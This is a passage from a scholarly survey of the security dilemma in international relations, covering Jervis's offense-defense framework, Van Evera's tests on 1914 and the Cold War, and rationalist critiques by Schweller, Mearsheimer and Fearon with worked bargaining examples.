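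A state can have defensive reasons for antisubmarine work. It may study antisubmarine warfare only to learn how to protect its own submarines, or it may need antisubmarine forces to keep ordinary submarines away from its shipping. Jervis also considered the objection that a state with more missiles could fight a limited nuclear war, destroying the other side's forces little by little while holding its cities hostage. A state would then need the same weapons for protection that an aggressor would want, and the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons would disappear. Jervis replied that nobody can start a limited war unless the other side seems likely to keep it limited, so the United States could reduce the danger by insisting that any nuclear war would get out of control. On this view, whether submarine missiles count as purely defensive depends partly on whether governments believe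 a nuclear war could stay limited.

### The four worlds

Jervis combined the balance with differentiation to get four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | 1. Doubly dangerous | 2. Security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Offensive and defensive postures differ** | 3. No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; security seekers can act differently from aggressors, and others get warning | 4. Doubly stable |

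In the doubly dangerous world, a security seeker buys the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Arms races are likely, and crises tend to turn into wars. Jervis wrote that no case fits this world completely, though Europe's leaders before the First World War believed they were in something close to it. In his nuclear version, each side relies on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons, and both sides know it.

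Jervis thought the second world, where offensive and defensive postures look alike but defense has the advantage, matched most periods of history. Attack was usually harder than defense, but the armies and mobile guns that backed up the forts could also support an invasion. The offset cost in this world is one half, so each response threatens the other side less than the move that prompted it. Governments can learn little about a neighbor from the type of weapons it buys, but they can learn something from the amount. A state that keeps fewer arms than its expected rival shows that it can't change the borders at present or doesn't want to. Heavy spending is harder to interpret, since a frightened state may spend as much as an aggressor but would relax if others conciliated it.

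Jervis illustrated the third world with a hypothetical case in which both sides rely on submarine missiles but have become very good at finding submarines. A security seeker could show restraint by not threatening the other side's submarines. But it would be tempted to hunt them to protect its cities. If it knew it would never exploit the advantage, it would probably assume that others had no reason to mind. The label "no security dilemma" is also too strong for this world because, by the first of Jervis's three reasons, a security seeker will buy offensive arms if defensive ones cost too much. Security seekers' forces then look like those of aggressors, which puts them in the doubly dangerous world.

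In the doubly stable world, no state needs offensive arms to be safe, so a state that buys them warns others that it may be planning aggression. Jervis placed the superpowers here if they relied on submarine missiles, could not find each other's submarines and did not take limited nuclear war seriously. Even then, they could clash over interests away from home. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, disputed how much states learn about each other in this world. He argued that when defense has the advantage, greedy states also have reason to buy defensive forces, so a security seeker must make large concessions to prove its aims. In his view, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if offense and defense differ and neither has the advantage. If he is right, states in the doubly stable world may be safe without having much reason to trust each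 other.

### Which parts of the theory need misperception

Jervis spent only a few pages of the 1978 article on error. He described a mistake Butterfield had identified, in which a government doesn't see that its own arms can frighten others into arming. For example, when the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical verse about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. Governments that make this mistake also treat expense as the only drawback of arms, so they buy too many. Jervis thought that two peaceful states making these mistakes would very likely end up with more conflict than their situation required.

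A government that knows about the security dilemma can still misjudge an adversary. In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited grievances and that fair treatment would satisfy him. Jervis wrote that their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order.

Most of the theory, however, applies to actors who see their situation clearly. The harm of being exploited, the expense of offsetting an attacker and the danger of waiting for the first blow are real, and a rational actor must take them into account. Jervis's best historical case is Germany before 1914, which lay between France and Russia and could not hold off both at once. Even a Germany with no wish to expand would almost have had to plan to defeat one of them quickly. But a Germany able to do that could dominate the Continent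 if the other stayed out of the war, so France and Russia had to deny it that ability. Jervis blamed German arrogance for making matters worse, but he thought that even wise leaders would have struggled to make Germany secure without alarming its neighbors.

Understanding a strategic situation accurately can make it more dangerous. In the 1950s, the superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, which gave each a reason to strike first in a crisis. Jervis argued that the decade would have been more dangerous if their leaders had understood this, because they would have felt more pressure to strike.

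The article explains less fully why a clear-sighted state should doubt a peaceful neighbor. Jervis's main answer is that no government can bind its successors. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, repeated that the problem remains even if states are certain that others' present intentions are benign. If a peaceful neighbor has a 2 percent chance each year of acquiring a greedy government that stays in power, the chance that it will have one within twenty years is about one in three. A state that needs twenty years to build a navy therefore has a reason to start now, while a state that can rearm as fast as its neighbor only has a reason to keep watch.

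In the 2001 article, Jervis also distinguished a security dilemma that rests on mistrust from a "deep" one. Much of the conflict caused by mistrust would disappear if each side could read the other's archives. In a deep security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifts in relative power, events outside their control or their own demands for security make safety unattainable. He wrote that such rivals have no missed opportunities to transform their relations. The spirals that Van Evera attributed to the security dilemma alone are of the deep kind.

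## Offense-defense theory tested on 1914 and the Cold War, 1984 to 2007

If Jervis was right, war should be more common in periods when attack is easy. Van Evera (1998) set out to test this in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. His central claim is that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He also thought that a false belief in easy conquest brings the same dangers, because governments act on what they believe.

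Van Evera used "easy" to mean easier than usual, since he thought that conquering is almost never easier than defending. One of his examples shows why the degree matters. Suppose A has twice B's forces, and a surprise attack or a few years of growth then gives B twice A's forces. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to win, neither side can conquer the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, A can conquer B before the change, and B can conquer A afterwards. In that case, B has a strong reason to launch the surprise attack, and A has a strong reason to go to war before B outgrows it.

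Van Evera listed ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely:

1. Even moderate states take territory, because aggression costs less and succeeds more often.
2. States that can't easily defend their borders expand to make themselves safe.
3. States resist one another's expansion more fiercely, because a rival can turn a small gain into a large one.
4. Striking first brings a greater reward.
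5. States that expect to decline have more reason to fight before they do.
6. Governments more often act without warning and dare others to undo the result, and the others more often respond with force.
7. Governments negotiate less and reach fewer agreements, because cheating pays better and small violations do more harm.
8. Governments keep more secrets, so rivals misjudge their strength.
9. States arm faster and in larger amounts.
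10. States choose offensive forces and alliances, which make conquest easier still.

Only opportunistic expansion, at the top of the list, requires a state to want more than safety. The rest can operate between states that seek only security, and some require no error. For example, a government that cannot see its rival's forces may rationally arm against the worst case, even if it does not think that case likely, because spending too little could be disastrous and spending too much is only wasteful. Glaser's objection that a state's estimate of its rival should not change without new information therefore does not apply to this reasoning.

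James Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, questioned the theory's central claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy. If conquest is easy, a state that goes to war risks total defeat, so it should take more care to avoid war. Van Evera conceded that the argument seemed logically sound but replied that very few policymakers in history had reasoned this way. His reply supports the theory as a description of how governments behave, but gives it less support as an account of how rational governments would behave. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* later modeled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, as the offensive advantage grows, the states' position first worsens and then improves somewhat.

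### Measuring the balance

Van Evera's offense-defense balance combines military technology and doctrine, geography, the popularity of governments, and diplomacy, which includes whether neutral powers will come to a victim's aid. According to a review from Air University Press, Richard Betts and other critics attacked this as a "gross megavariable" and complained that it still left out states' relative strength and main interests. Van Evera thought military factors favored neither side from 1856 to 1871, but he counted the period as favorable to attackers because Britain and Russia had largely stopped intervening against them.

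Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance more narrowly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent 100 and an attacker would have to spend 300 to take its land, the balance is 3. Jervis's offset cost is roughly the inverse of this ratio, so at a balance of 3 the defender can offset each dollar of attacking forces for about 33 cents. The endless arms race described earlier, with an offset cost of 1.2, corresponds to a balance of about 0.83.

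Technology, terrain and the attacker's goal all affect the ratio because they change how much force an attacker needs. Taking a border province, for example, usually requires less force than taking a whole country. Glaser and Kaufmann also assume that both sides use their forces about as well as they can, so the measure excludes blunders. Between 1939 and 1941, Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong defensive positions and into newly seized territory, which made it far easier for Germany to attack. Van Evera counted this as a shift toward offense, but under Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption it was a Soviet mistake that did not change the balance. The ratio also leaves out rescue by neutral states because it compares only the two opponents' forces.

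Assuming good strategy helps test whether rational actors can spiral, because it isolates how hard conquest would be between states that make no military mistakes. But it makes the measure harder to check against history, where a quick victory may reflect an easy attack or a badly led defense. Scholars still use the approach. Cogan and Panda's *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* takes cost, territorial goals, good strategy and how forces fight from Glaser and Kaufmann to assess whether drones favor Taiwan's defense. It concludes that drones can help if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and counter China's drones.

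Some critics doubted that anyone could measure the balance at all. Jack Levy, an American political scientist, surveyed the history of military technology in 1984 and judged the concept too vague to be useful. Keir Lieber objected that sorting weapons into offensive and defensive is subjective and inaccurate. Railroads support his objection. Jervis had suggested mobility as the main sign of an offensive weapon. Railroads made armies more mobile, but in the First World War they helped defenders, who could use their own lines while the invaders could not. Large armies helped revolutionary France sweep past border forts, but by 1914 armies were large enough to cover the whole western front, which left attackers no way around them.

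Glaser and Kaufmann thought critics had exaggerated how hard the offense-defense balance is to measure. Their ratio requires an estimate of what an attack would cost given everything both sides have, but it does not require anyone to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. This answers the objection for the balance but not for differentiation, because a security seeker that hopes to show its aims by buying defensive weapons still needs its neighbors to recognize them as defensive.

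A state may also prepare to attack for reasons unrelated to how easy conquest is. France needed some ability to attack Germany in 1938 and 1939 to protect Czechoslovakia and Poland. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, made a similar argument about 1914, when several powers had allies who depended on them to attack. Van Evera accepted that offensive forces can lower the risk of war when a state that wants no territory faces an aggressor. But he thought such forces deter more than they provoke only if the aggressor knows that it caused the hostility and that the other state has no aggressive aims against it, and only if it cannot destroy the forces threatening it. He considered these conditions rare.

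### Two centuries of European wars

For each period, Van Evera estimated the real offense-defense balance in Europe, the balance leaders perceived, and the amount of war among the great powers.

| Period | Real balance favored | Leaders thought it favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
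| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

In Van Evera's table, war was rare whenever leaders thought that defenders had the advantage. The actual balance between offense and defense fits nearly as well, and it differs from the perceived balance only for 1890 to 1918. The table's evidence that beliefs matter more than realities therefore comes from that period alone. Van Evera also made the estimates himself, from historical accounts, and he knew which periods had been violent.

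Even if his estimates are right, not every war that fits the pattern involved a security dilemma. In 1859, British and Russian neutrality let France and Sardinia take Lombardy from Austria. In 1864, Prussia and Austria took Schleswig-Holstein from Denmark while other powers did not intervene, and Prussia then defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Van Evera describes these as wars of opportunistic expansion. They support his claim that easy conquest leads to war, but a greedy state can attack an easy target without a spiral.

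Believing that defense has the advantage can also be dangerous. Van Evera thought that Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated the power of attack in the late 1930s, so they were less alarmed by German expansion and did less to stop it, while Hitler believed that conquest was easy. Van Evera doubted that a shared belief in offense would have been safer. The other powers would have resisted Hitler harder, but they would also have been quicker to fight, and an early crisis such as his remilitarization of the Rhineland would probably have started the war.

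Van Evera considered his tests on China and the United States weaker. The number of independent Chinese states fell from two hundred in the eighth century BCE to one in the late third century. He took this decline as a measure of the offense's growing strength, but it also resulted from the wars that the offense is supposed to explain. The United States fought other great powers three times in two centuries, against an average of five for Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Its safety may be the reason, but the United States also shared no borders with them.

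Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the theory statistically on the international system as a whole. They used event-count models, which estimate how possible causes affect the number of events in a period. They tested whether shifts in the offense-defense balance have an important effect on the number of wars and militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They also tested whether the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do. The results cast doubt on the theory, and rival theories provided an important part of the explanation.

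However, a test at this level provides little evidence about particular neighbors. Britain, behind the Channel, and Germany, with an open eastern border, faced different dangers in the same year. The result therefore counts more against Van Evera's claim about whole eras than against the claim that two neighbors are in more danger when each could easily overrun the other.

### The cult of the offensive

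Van Evera's claim that beliefs matter more than realities depends heavily on the First World War. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) argued that European armies had come to glorify attack and that civilian leaders and the public assumed it had the advantage. He considered this "cult of the offensive" a principal cause of the war. The belief was wrong because accurate rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came, and railroads let them bring up reinforcements faster than the invaders could.

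In Van Evera's account, this belief made each government's precautions more dangerous. General Joseph Joffre argued in 1913 that France needed a larger standing army because the outcome would be settled before reservists could mobilize, which would take three or four weeks. Russia planned to defend itself by attacking, and Britain and France did not feel able to restrain Russia because they needed it as an ally. German leaders discounted British power because they expected to overrun France before Britain could save it. A land arms race from 1912 to 1914 also made Germany fear that its position would soon weaken, which was part of the reason Germany and Austria tried to force a confrontation in July 1914. Russia and France then mobilized early to avoid being caught unprepared.

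The German war plan shows how much could depend on the mistake of overestimating the offense. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the general staff, had planned to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. Van Evera wrote in a 1984 article that the plan's logic depended on belief in the offense (the history site Roads to the Great War reprinted the passage in 2023). He thought a plan to fight only in the east would have served Germany better and might have kept the war in Eastern Europe. If he is right, Jervis's best historical case of a dilemma without error rested on an error, because the defense was strong enough in 1914 that Germany might have been able to hold off France and Russia at once.

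Exaggerating the strength of the offense is a different mistake from the one Butterfield described, because it concerns how a war would go, not how a government looks to others. A civilian leader who trusted the generals could have made it and still been rational in the sense used here. The generals are harder to excuse, and Van Evera could not explain why people make this mistake so often. On his reading, a better understanding of modern weapons would have removed much of the danger without anyone having to prove peaceful intentions.

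In *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, Lieber (2007) used newer historical work to reject this account. He argued that German leaders provoked the war in order to dominate Europe and knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. In his view they had no bold plan for quick victory, did not lose control of events, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

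According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Schlieffen was convinced that Germany could defeat France within weeks. Plans under both him and his successor, Helmuth von Moltke, called for a powerful attack to end the war in the west as soon as possible. But German military leaders disagreed about whether a short war was possible, and Moltke himself came to expect a long one even if the army carried out the plan. This supports Lieber's account of what Moltke expected more than his claim that Germany had no plan for quick victory.

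If Lieber is right, German leaders knew that conquest was hard and attacked anyway, so neither the real offense-defense balance nor their belief about it explains the decision. That would be a serious problem for the table. Germany would have been a greedy actor with largely accurate beliefs, its neighbors would have been right to arm, and the war could be explained without a spiral.

However, even a state that does not fear a first strike may seek dominance because it expects to become weaker and thinks that nothing else will keep it safe. In his 2001 article, Jervis noted that many Germans before 1914 saw their choice as "world power or decline". He argued that conciliating a state whose insecurity nobody can relieve is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. Lieber's evidence that Germany wanted to dominate Europe therefore leaves open whether Germany was greedy or frightened,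 though its neighbors might have had to resist it either way.

### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

After 1945, nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike made conquest among the great powers virtually impossible, so the theory implies that the superpowers could have relaxed. Van Evera attributed their rivalry to another misjudgment, arguing that leaders were slow to grasp how much safer the new weapons had made them and that both sides competed far harder than they needed to. In his article, Jervis asked whether the two sides wanted only security.

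Jervis reasoned that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, both sides should have been preoccupied with defense, regretted the conflict, and looked for ways to reduce it. They should have seized chances to expand only if they thought their safety required it, and fear of exploitation should have been the main obstacle to a settlement. Because fear and ambition can produce the same hostile acts, he could not judge by behavior alone and turned to archival evidence about motives.

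Jervis found that the Soviet Union fits the description poorly. Stalin took advantage of opportunities in northern Iran, Turkey and Korea, though he was cautious where he expected strong Western resistance. He approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 because he was convinced that the United States would not fight. Jervis also doubted that anyone could have reassured Stalin, who regarded the Western powers as inherently hostile and needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute rule at home. Stalin's successors expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help. In Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that conflict would be inevitable if the United States meant to confine communism to the countries that already had it.

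The United States would gladly have kept the existing order unchanged, but its leaders did not think the Soviet Union would accept that. Their first official statement of Cold War aims called for reducing Soviet power until it no longer threatened others. Jervis considered the American motive defensive, but American efforts to exploit opportunities had the same effects as expansion. This made the situation a "deep" security dilemma in his sense, one that better information about motives would not have resolved.

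Jervis attributed the persistence of the rivalry under nuclear deterrence to two beliefs, both especially strong on the American side. Because neither side could rationally start an all-out war, each thought it had to demonstrate resolve to make its threats believable. American leaders also thought that if they failed to defend one country, adversaries would expect them to abandon others. A change of government in Africa or Asia could then look like a threat to American security, although it did not weaken American missiles. These beliefs need not have been errors, since a rational government could act this way if its rivals really did draw such conclusions. But they could make one side's defense look like aggression to the other even when neither could conquer its rival.

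Whether a clash counts as a security dilemma can depend on how far back one traces the motives. Recent scholarship suggested that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to increase pressure on the Western position in Berlin, which was an offensive aim. But Jervis thought Khrushchev's goals in Berlin were largely defensive: to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, limit American subversion in Eastern Europe and support the East German government. During the missile crisis, fear made both leaders more restrained. Kennedy secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, perhaps unnecessarily, and Khrushchev did not hold out for more. Fearon argued that states take more care when defeat would be total, and the same reasoning applies here to the risk of mutual destruction.

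Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was "at best" a clash of social systems, in which mutual security was out of reach. He doubted that even the best diplomacy could have ended the conflict before Gorbachev stopped seeing international politics as class struggle. He acknowledged that even complete records might not show how either side would have responded to a different policy.

The arms competition is a better candidate for a security dilemma, at least from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union also had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Jervis found that leaders on both sides feared inferiority more than they hoped to gain from superiority. Most American civilians who wanted superiority wanted it as insurance. Two sides cannot both be superior, so the race could not end while each thought it needed superiority to be safe. Mutual security became possible only when leaders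 gave up the hope of superiority in return for limits that kept the other side from achieving it.

The Soviet Union kept a larger army in Europe than it needed to control its allies, and it equipped and trained it to attack. Western governments had to assume the worst, so the United States built larger nuclear forces and developed more options for using them, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. Jervis found no sign that Soviet leaders seriously planned an unprovoked invasion after 1950, and he thought a defensive posture would have made them safer. They kept the offensive posture because few civilian leaders knew much about it, and because Brezhnev and his immediate successors did not want to challenge the military.

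## Objections from rational-choice theory, 1994 to 1997

In the mid-1990s, several American political scientists challenged Jervis by asking why two rational states that want only safety can't find out what the other wants or make a deal to avoid fighting. They disagreed about whether conflict between rational states requires at least one of them to be greedy.

### Whether the dilemma needs a greedy state

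Mitzen's *Ontological Security in World Politics* (2006) summarizes the argument Randall Schweller made in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). If everyone knows that all states are greedy, they are insecure but face no dilemma, since arming is plainly the right choice. If everyone knows that all states are security seekers, they are secure. On this reasoning, when real states go on arming and fighting, at least one of them probably wants more than safety.

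The objection is strong for some of the historical cases. Lieber's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union both seem to have wanted more than safety, and a theory that assumes all states act from fear will explain them wrongly. But Schweller's argument depends on states knowing each other's motives. Suppose two security seekers each think the other is 20 percent likely to be greedy, and that being caught unarmed means conquest. With the earlier payoff of −5 for that outcome, each needs to be 87.5 percent confident that the other will hold back. Neither can be more than 80 percent confident, so both arm even though neither is greedy.

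Alexander Wendt, a critic of realism, had also used predatory states to explain how anarchy becomes competitive. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser answered that uncertainty about motives, a weaker assumption, is enough to explain competition when one state's defenses threaten another.

A weaker form of Schweller's point holds. Greedy states have to be a real possibility, though neither state in a given arms race has to be greedy. Rational suspicion needs some basis, and if no government had ever been greedy or seemed likely to become so, it would be hard to justify a belief that one's neighbor is 20 percent likely to be greedy.

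Some of the dispute is about definitions. Tang (2010), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, rejected the idea of "defensive" expansion and treated expansion as a sign of malign intentions, whatever drives it. By his definitions, the early Cold War was a spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign. This approach makes it much easier to find an aggressor behind a war, but it removes Glaser's distinction between states that expand out of fear and those that expand out of greed.

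John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought that conflict did not require greed. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he assumed that states live in anarchy, have some ability to attack, can never be certain of one another's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically. He concluded that every state should want to be the strongest, because a larger lead makes it safer. If so, a security seeker behaves much as a greedy state would, and it gains little by learning whether its neighbor is greedy or only wants security.

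Mearsheimer is right that certainty is impossible, but his argument has the same weakness as Herz's, because some doubt does not always justify arming. Glaser argued that states should not assume the worst when uncertain, because doing so can lead to overly competitive policies that provoke others.

Seeking dominance can also make a state less safe. Kenneth Waltz, whose work Mearsheimer built on, warned that excessive strength may lead other states to arm and combine against the strongest state. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and International Politics*, notes that this implies a parabola, with added power making a state safer up to a point and less safe beyond it. Suppose four states have 25 divisions each and one of them doubles its army to 50. It can outmatch any single neighbor, but the other three have 75 divisions between them and a new reason to act together. Mearsheimer's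 advice is more convincing where the others cannot combine, or where a state can gain a decisive lead before they do.

### Why rational states should be able to make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that they lose lives and money by fighting. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. To explain war, one must therefore identify what prevents them from doing so.

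Fearon imagined two states, A and B, that dispute a territory. A's share is *x*, a number between 0 and 1, and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything otherwise. The war costs A an amount *c*A and B an amount *c*B, in the same units as the territory. War is then worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. A prefers peace if *x* is more than *p* − *c*A, and B prefers peace if *x* is less than *p* + *c*B. The settlements between these two limits form the bargaining range, which exists as long as war costs both sides something.

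If the odds are even and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. If A is stronger and would win 80 percent of the time, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9 but stays just as wide. The weaker state gets a worse deal, but weakness alone is not a reason for war.

The result assumes that the territory can be divided, that neither government likes to gamble for its own sake, and that there is some true probability of victory, whether or not the two sides know it or agree on it.

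Fearon thought that the usual arguments from anarchy explain why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why attack beats every available bargain. He made the same objection to spiral arguments. Suppose one state arms and frightens its neighbor into attacking. If the first state foresaw the attack, it must have preferred war to every deal it could have offered, but the bargaining range contains deals that both states prefer to war. If it did not foresee the attack, it miscalculated, and someone has to explain why the two states could not have cleared up the mistake by talking.

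This objection applies only to the step from mutual fear to war. Fearon accepted that the security dilemma may well lead to arms races and competition for territory, and most of what Jervis wrote in 1978 concerns why states arm and feel unsafe.

### Fearon's three explanations

Fearon found three reasons why rational states might still miss a deal:

1. They have private information about their strength or their willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it.
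2. They face a commitment problem, which means that a deal both would prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it.
3. The thing in dispute cannot be divided.

Fearon was least convinced by indivisibility, the idea that states fight because they can't divide what they are disputing. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which is hard to divide. But states can usually get around this problem by paying each other, linking issues, or taking turns. When they can't, he thought, the obstacle is more likely to be domestic politics than the nature of the disputed good.

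Private information can keep two states from seeing that there are bargains both would prefer to war. If A and B each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each values war at 0.6 after its costs and will not accept less, but no split gives both sides 0.6. Fearon followed the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if one side knows something the other doesn't.

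Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew better how good its own army had become. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

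The same problem arises when a state does not know how much war would cost its rival. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and costs are measured as shares of the disputed territory. War would cost A 0.1, and A thinks it is equally likely to cost B 0.02 or 0.3. A can demand 0.52 of the territory, which B will accept in either case, or 0.8, which B will accept only if war would cost it 0.3. The larger demand gives A 0.8 if B accepts and a war worth 0.4 if B refuses. That averages 0.6, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 50 percent risk of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that war would cost it little, because it would have reason to say so in either case.

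Explanations like this one identify when war is possible, but they don't predict which disputes will end in it. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon had a doubt about the version of his explanation that concerns military strength. Rational leaders who meet unexpectedly firm resistance in a crisis should lower their estimate of their chances in a war, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had reasoned this way. He suggested that limits on people's reasoning might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

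Ordinary versions of the security dilemma, in which two peaceful states mistrust each other, also rest on private information, but the information is about the states' aims. The incentives to lie differ too, since a bargaining state pretends to be tougher than it is, while a greedy state pretends to be more peaceful. A peaceful state cannot reassure its neighbor with words, because a greedy state would say the same thing.

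### When neither side can keep a promise

Fearon's commitment problems come closest to the security dilemma that Jervis later called "deep", which would persist even if each side could read the other's archives. In Fearon's models of these problems, the two states know each other's motives perfectly, and anarchy matters because nobody can hold them to a deal. Fearon also applied this reasoning to the security dilemma in a footnote, arguing that without anarchy, states could commit to using their weapons only for defense, so one side's weapons would not threaten the other.

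One commitment problem arises when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares it to the problem of two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Each would gladly promise to leave the other alone, but without a sheriff neither can rely on the promise. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may be killed before he can retaliate.

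In the earlier example, with even odds and costs of 0.1 for each state, suppose that whichever side attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so A and B will each keep the peace only if they get at least 0.6 of the territory, which is impossible because there is only 1 to share. In general, no peaceful split exists when a state's chance of winning is higher if it strikes first than if it is attacked by more than the two sides' combined costs. Here the difference is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.2. If the side that struck first won only 55 percent of the time, any split giving A between 0.45 and 0.55 would still keep the peace.

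Both states in this example want the whole territory. Two security seekers would not, and the same odds would affect them differently. Suppose each security seeker already holds half the territory, does not value the other half, and loses its own half if it loses a war.

| | Worth to a security seeker |
|---|---|
| Peace | 0.50 |
| It attacks and the other does not | 0.25 |
| Both attack | 0.15 |
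| The other attacks and it does not | 0.05 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Neither state would attack a neighbor it expected to stay peaceful, but either would attack if it thought the other had less than about a 29 percent chance of holding back. Schweller later conceded that strong incentives to strike first might create a real dilemma even among states that all seek security. The table only partly supports him, because mutual peace is also an equilibrium. Fearon doubted that two states would have trouble agreeing on peace if coordination were the only obstacle, since both prefer peace and can talk.

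First-strike advantages are probably more dangerous in combination with other causes. Fearon pointed out that the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, so the perceived advantage of attacking first cannot have ruled out every peaceful settlement. He thought it had narrowed the range of settlements, so fewer provocations were needed to commit both sides to war.

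Preventive war is a different commitment problem, and Fearon thought it more common. Suppose the territory is worth 1 a year and each state values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so owning it forever is worth 10. War costs each side 1. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will win 70 percent of the time. War next year would then be worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 to B, the same as getting 0.2 a year forever. A will therefore demand 0.8 every year from then on, and B will have to accept.

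If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it doesn't, the best A can offer is the whole territory this year, worth 1, followed by 0.2 a year, which is worth 1.8 today. The total is only 2.8, so B attacks. Yet a permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, and war is worth only 4. A would promise an equal split, but next year it will have reason to ask for more and nobody can stop it. If A's odds were going to rise only to 55 percent, B could get up to 4.15 from peace, and a generous enough offer this year would prevent the war.

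In this model B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects A to invade. Fearon used the model to interpret German and Austrian fears of Russia before 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded either country, but it would have pressed harder in the Balkans, where Austria felt vulnerable. Fearon thought a Russian promise to stay out of Austria's way would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. He added that this fear was probably not the only cause of the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

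A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. Fearon interpreted this as a way to reduce the rivals' incentive for preventive war.

States may also bargain over something that would make one side stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because the Finns believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union attacked. Both governments may have wished to avoid the Winter War that followed. Of Fearon's examples, this is the nearest to Jervis's definition of the security dilemma, since giving the Soviet Union the islands for its protection would have left Finland more exposed. It is an awkward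 example of a conflict between states that fully understand each other's motives, though, because the Finns had just watched what Stalin did to the Baltic states.

Fearon's work on commitment problems shows that rational states can go to war without any doubt about each other's motives. But the rising state in his model takes a larger share as soon as it can. A pure security seeker would not, and a neighbor certain of this would have no reason to attack it. Fearon therefore showed that states with conflicting interests can fight even when they know each other's motives. He had not yet shown that such states would also keep building arms, a subject he returned to in a 2018 model.

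### Why a rival's fear matters

Glaser acknowledged in 1997 that Fearon's puzzle about compromise remained, but he thought Jervis's theory also had a gap earlier in its argument. Jervis had said that one state's arms make another less safe, but he had not fully explained why a selfish, rational state should care about the other's safety.

Jervis argued in 1976 that when one state arms, the other will arm in response, leaving the first with too little security. Glaser objected that this explains only why a state loses the safety it gained from its build-up, not why it ends up less safe than before. If A adds ten warships and B adds enough to cancel them, A has wasted its money but is in no more danger.

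A can end up worse off if both sides buy forces that are better at attacking than defending. Each can then overrun the other more easily than before, even if they are still equally strong. A can also end up worse off if the build-up changes what B wants. A frightened B puts more value on a buffer zone, or on weakening A while it still can, which makes B harder to deter. B may also infer that A is greedy, which frightens it further.

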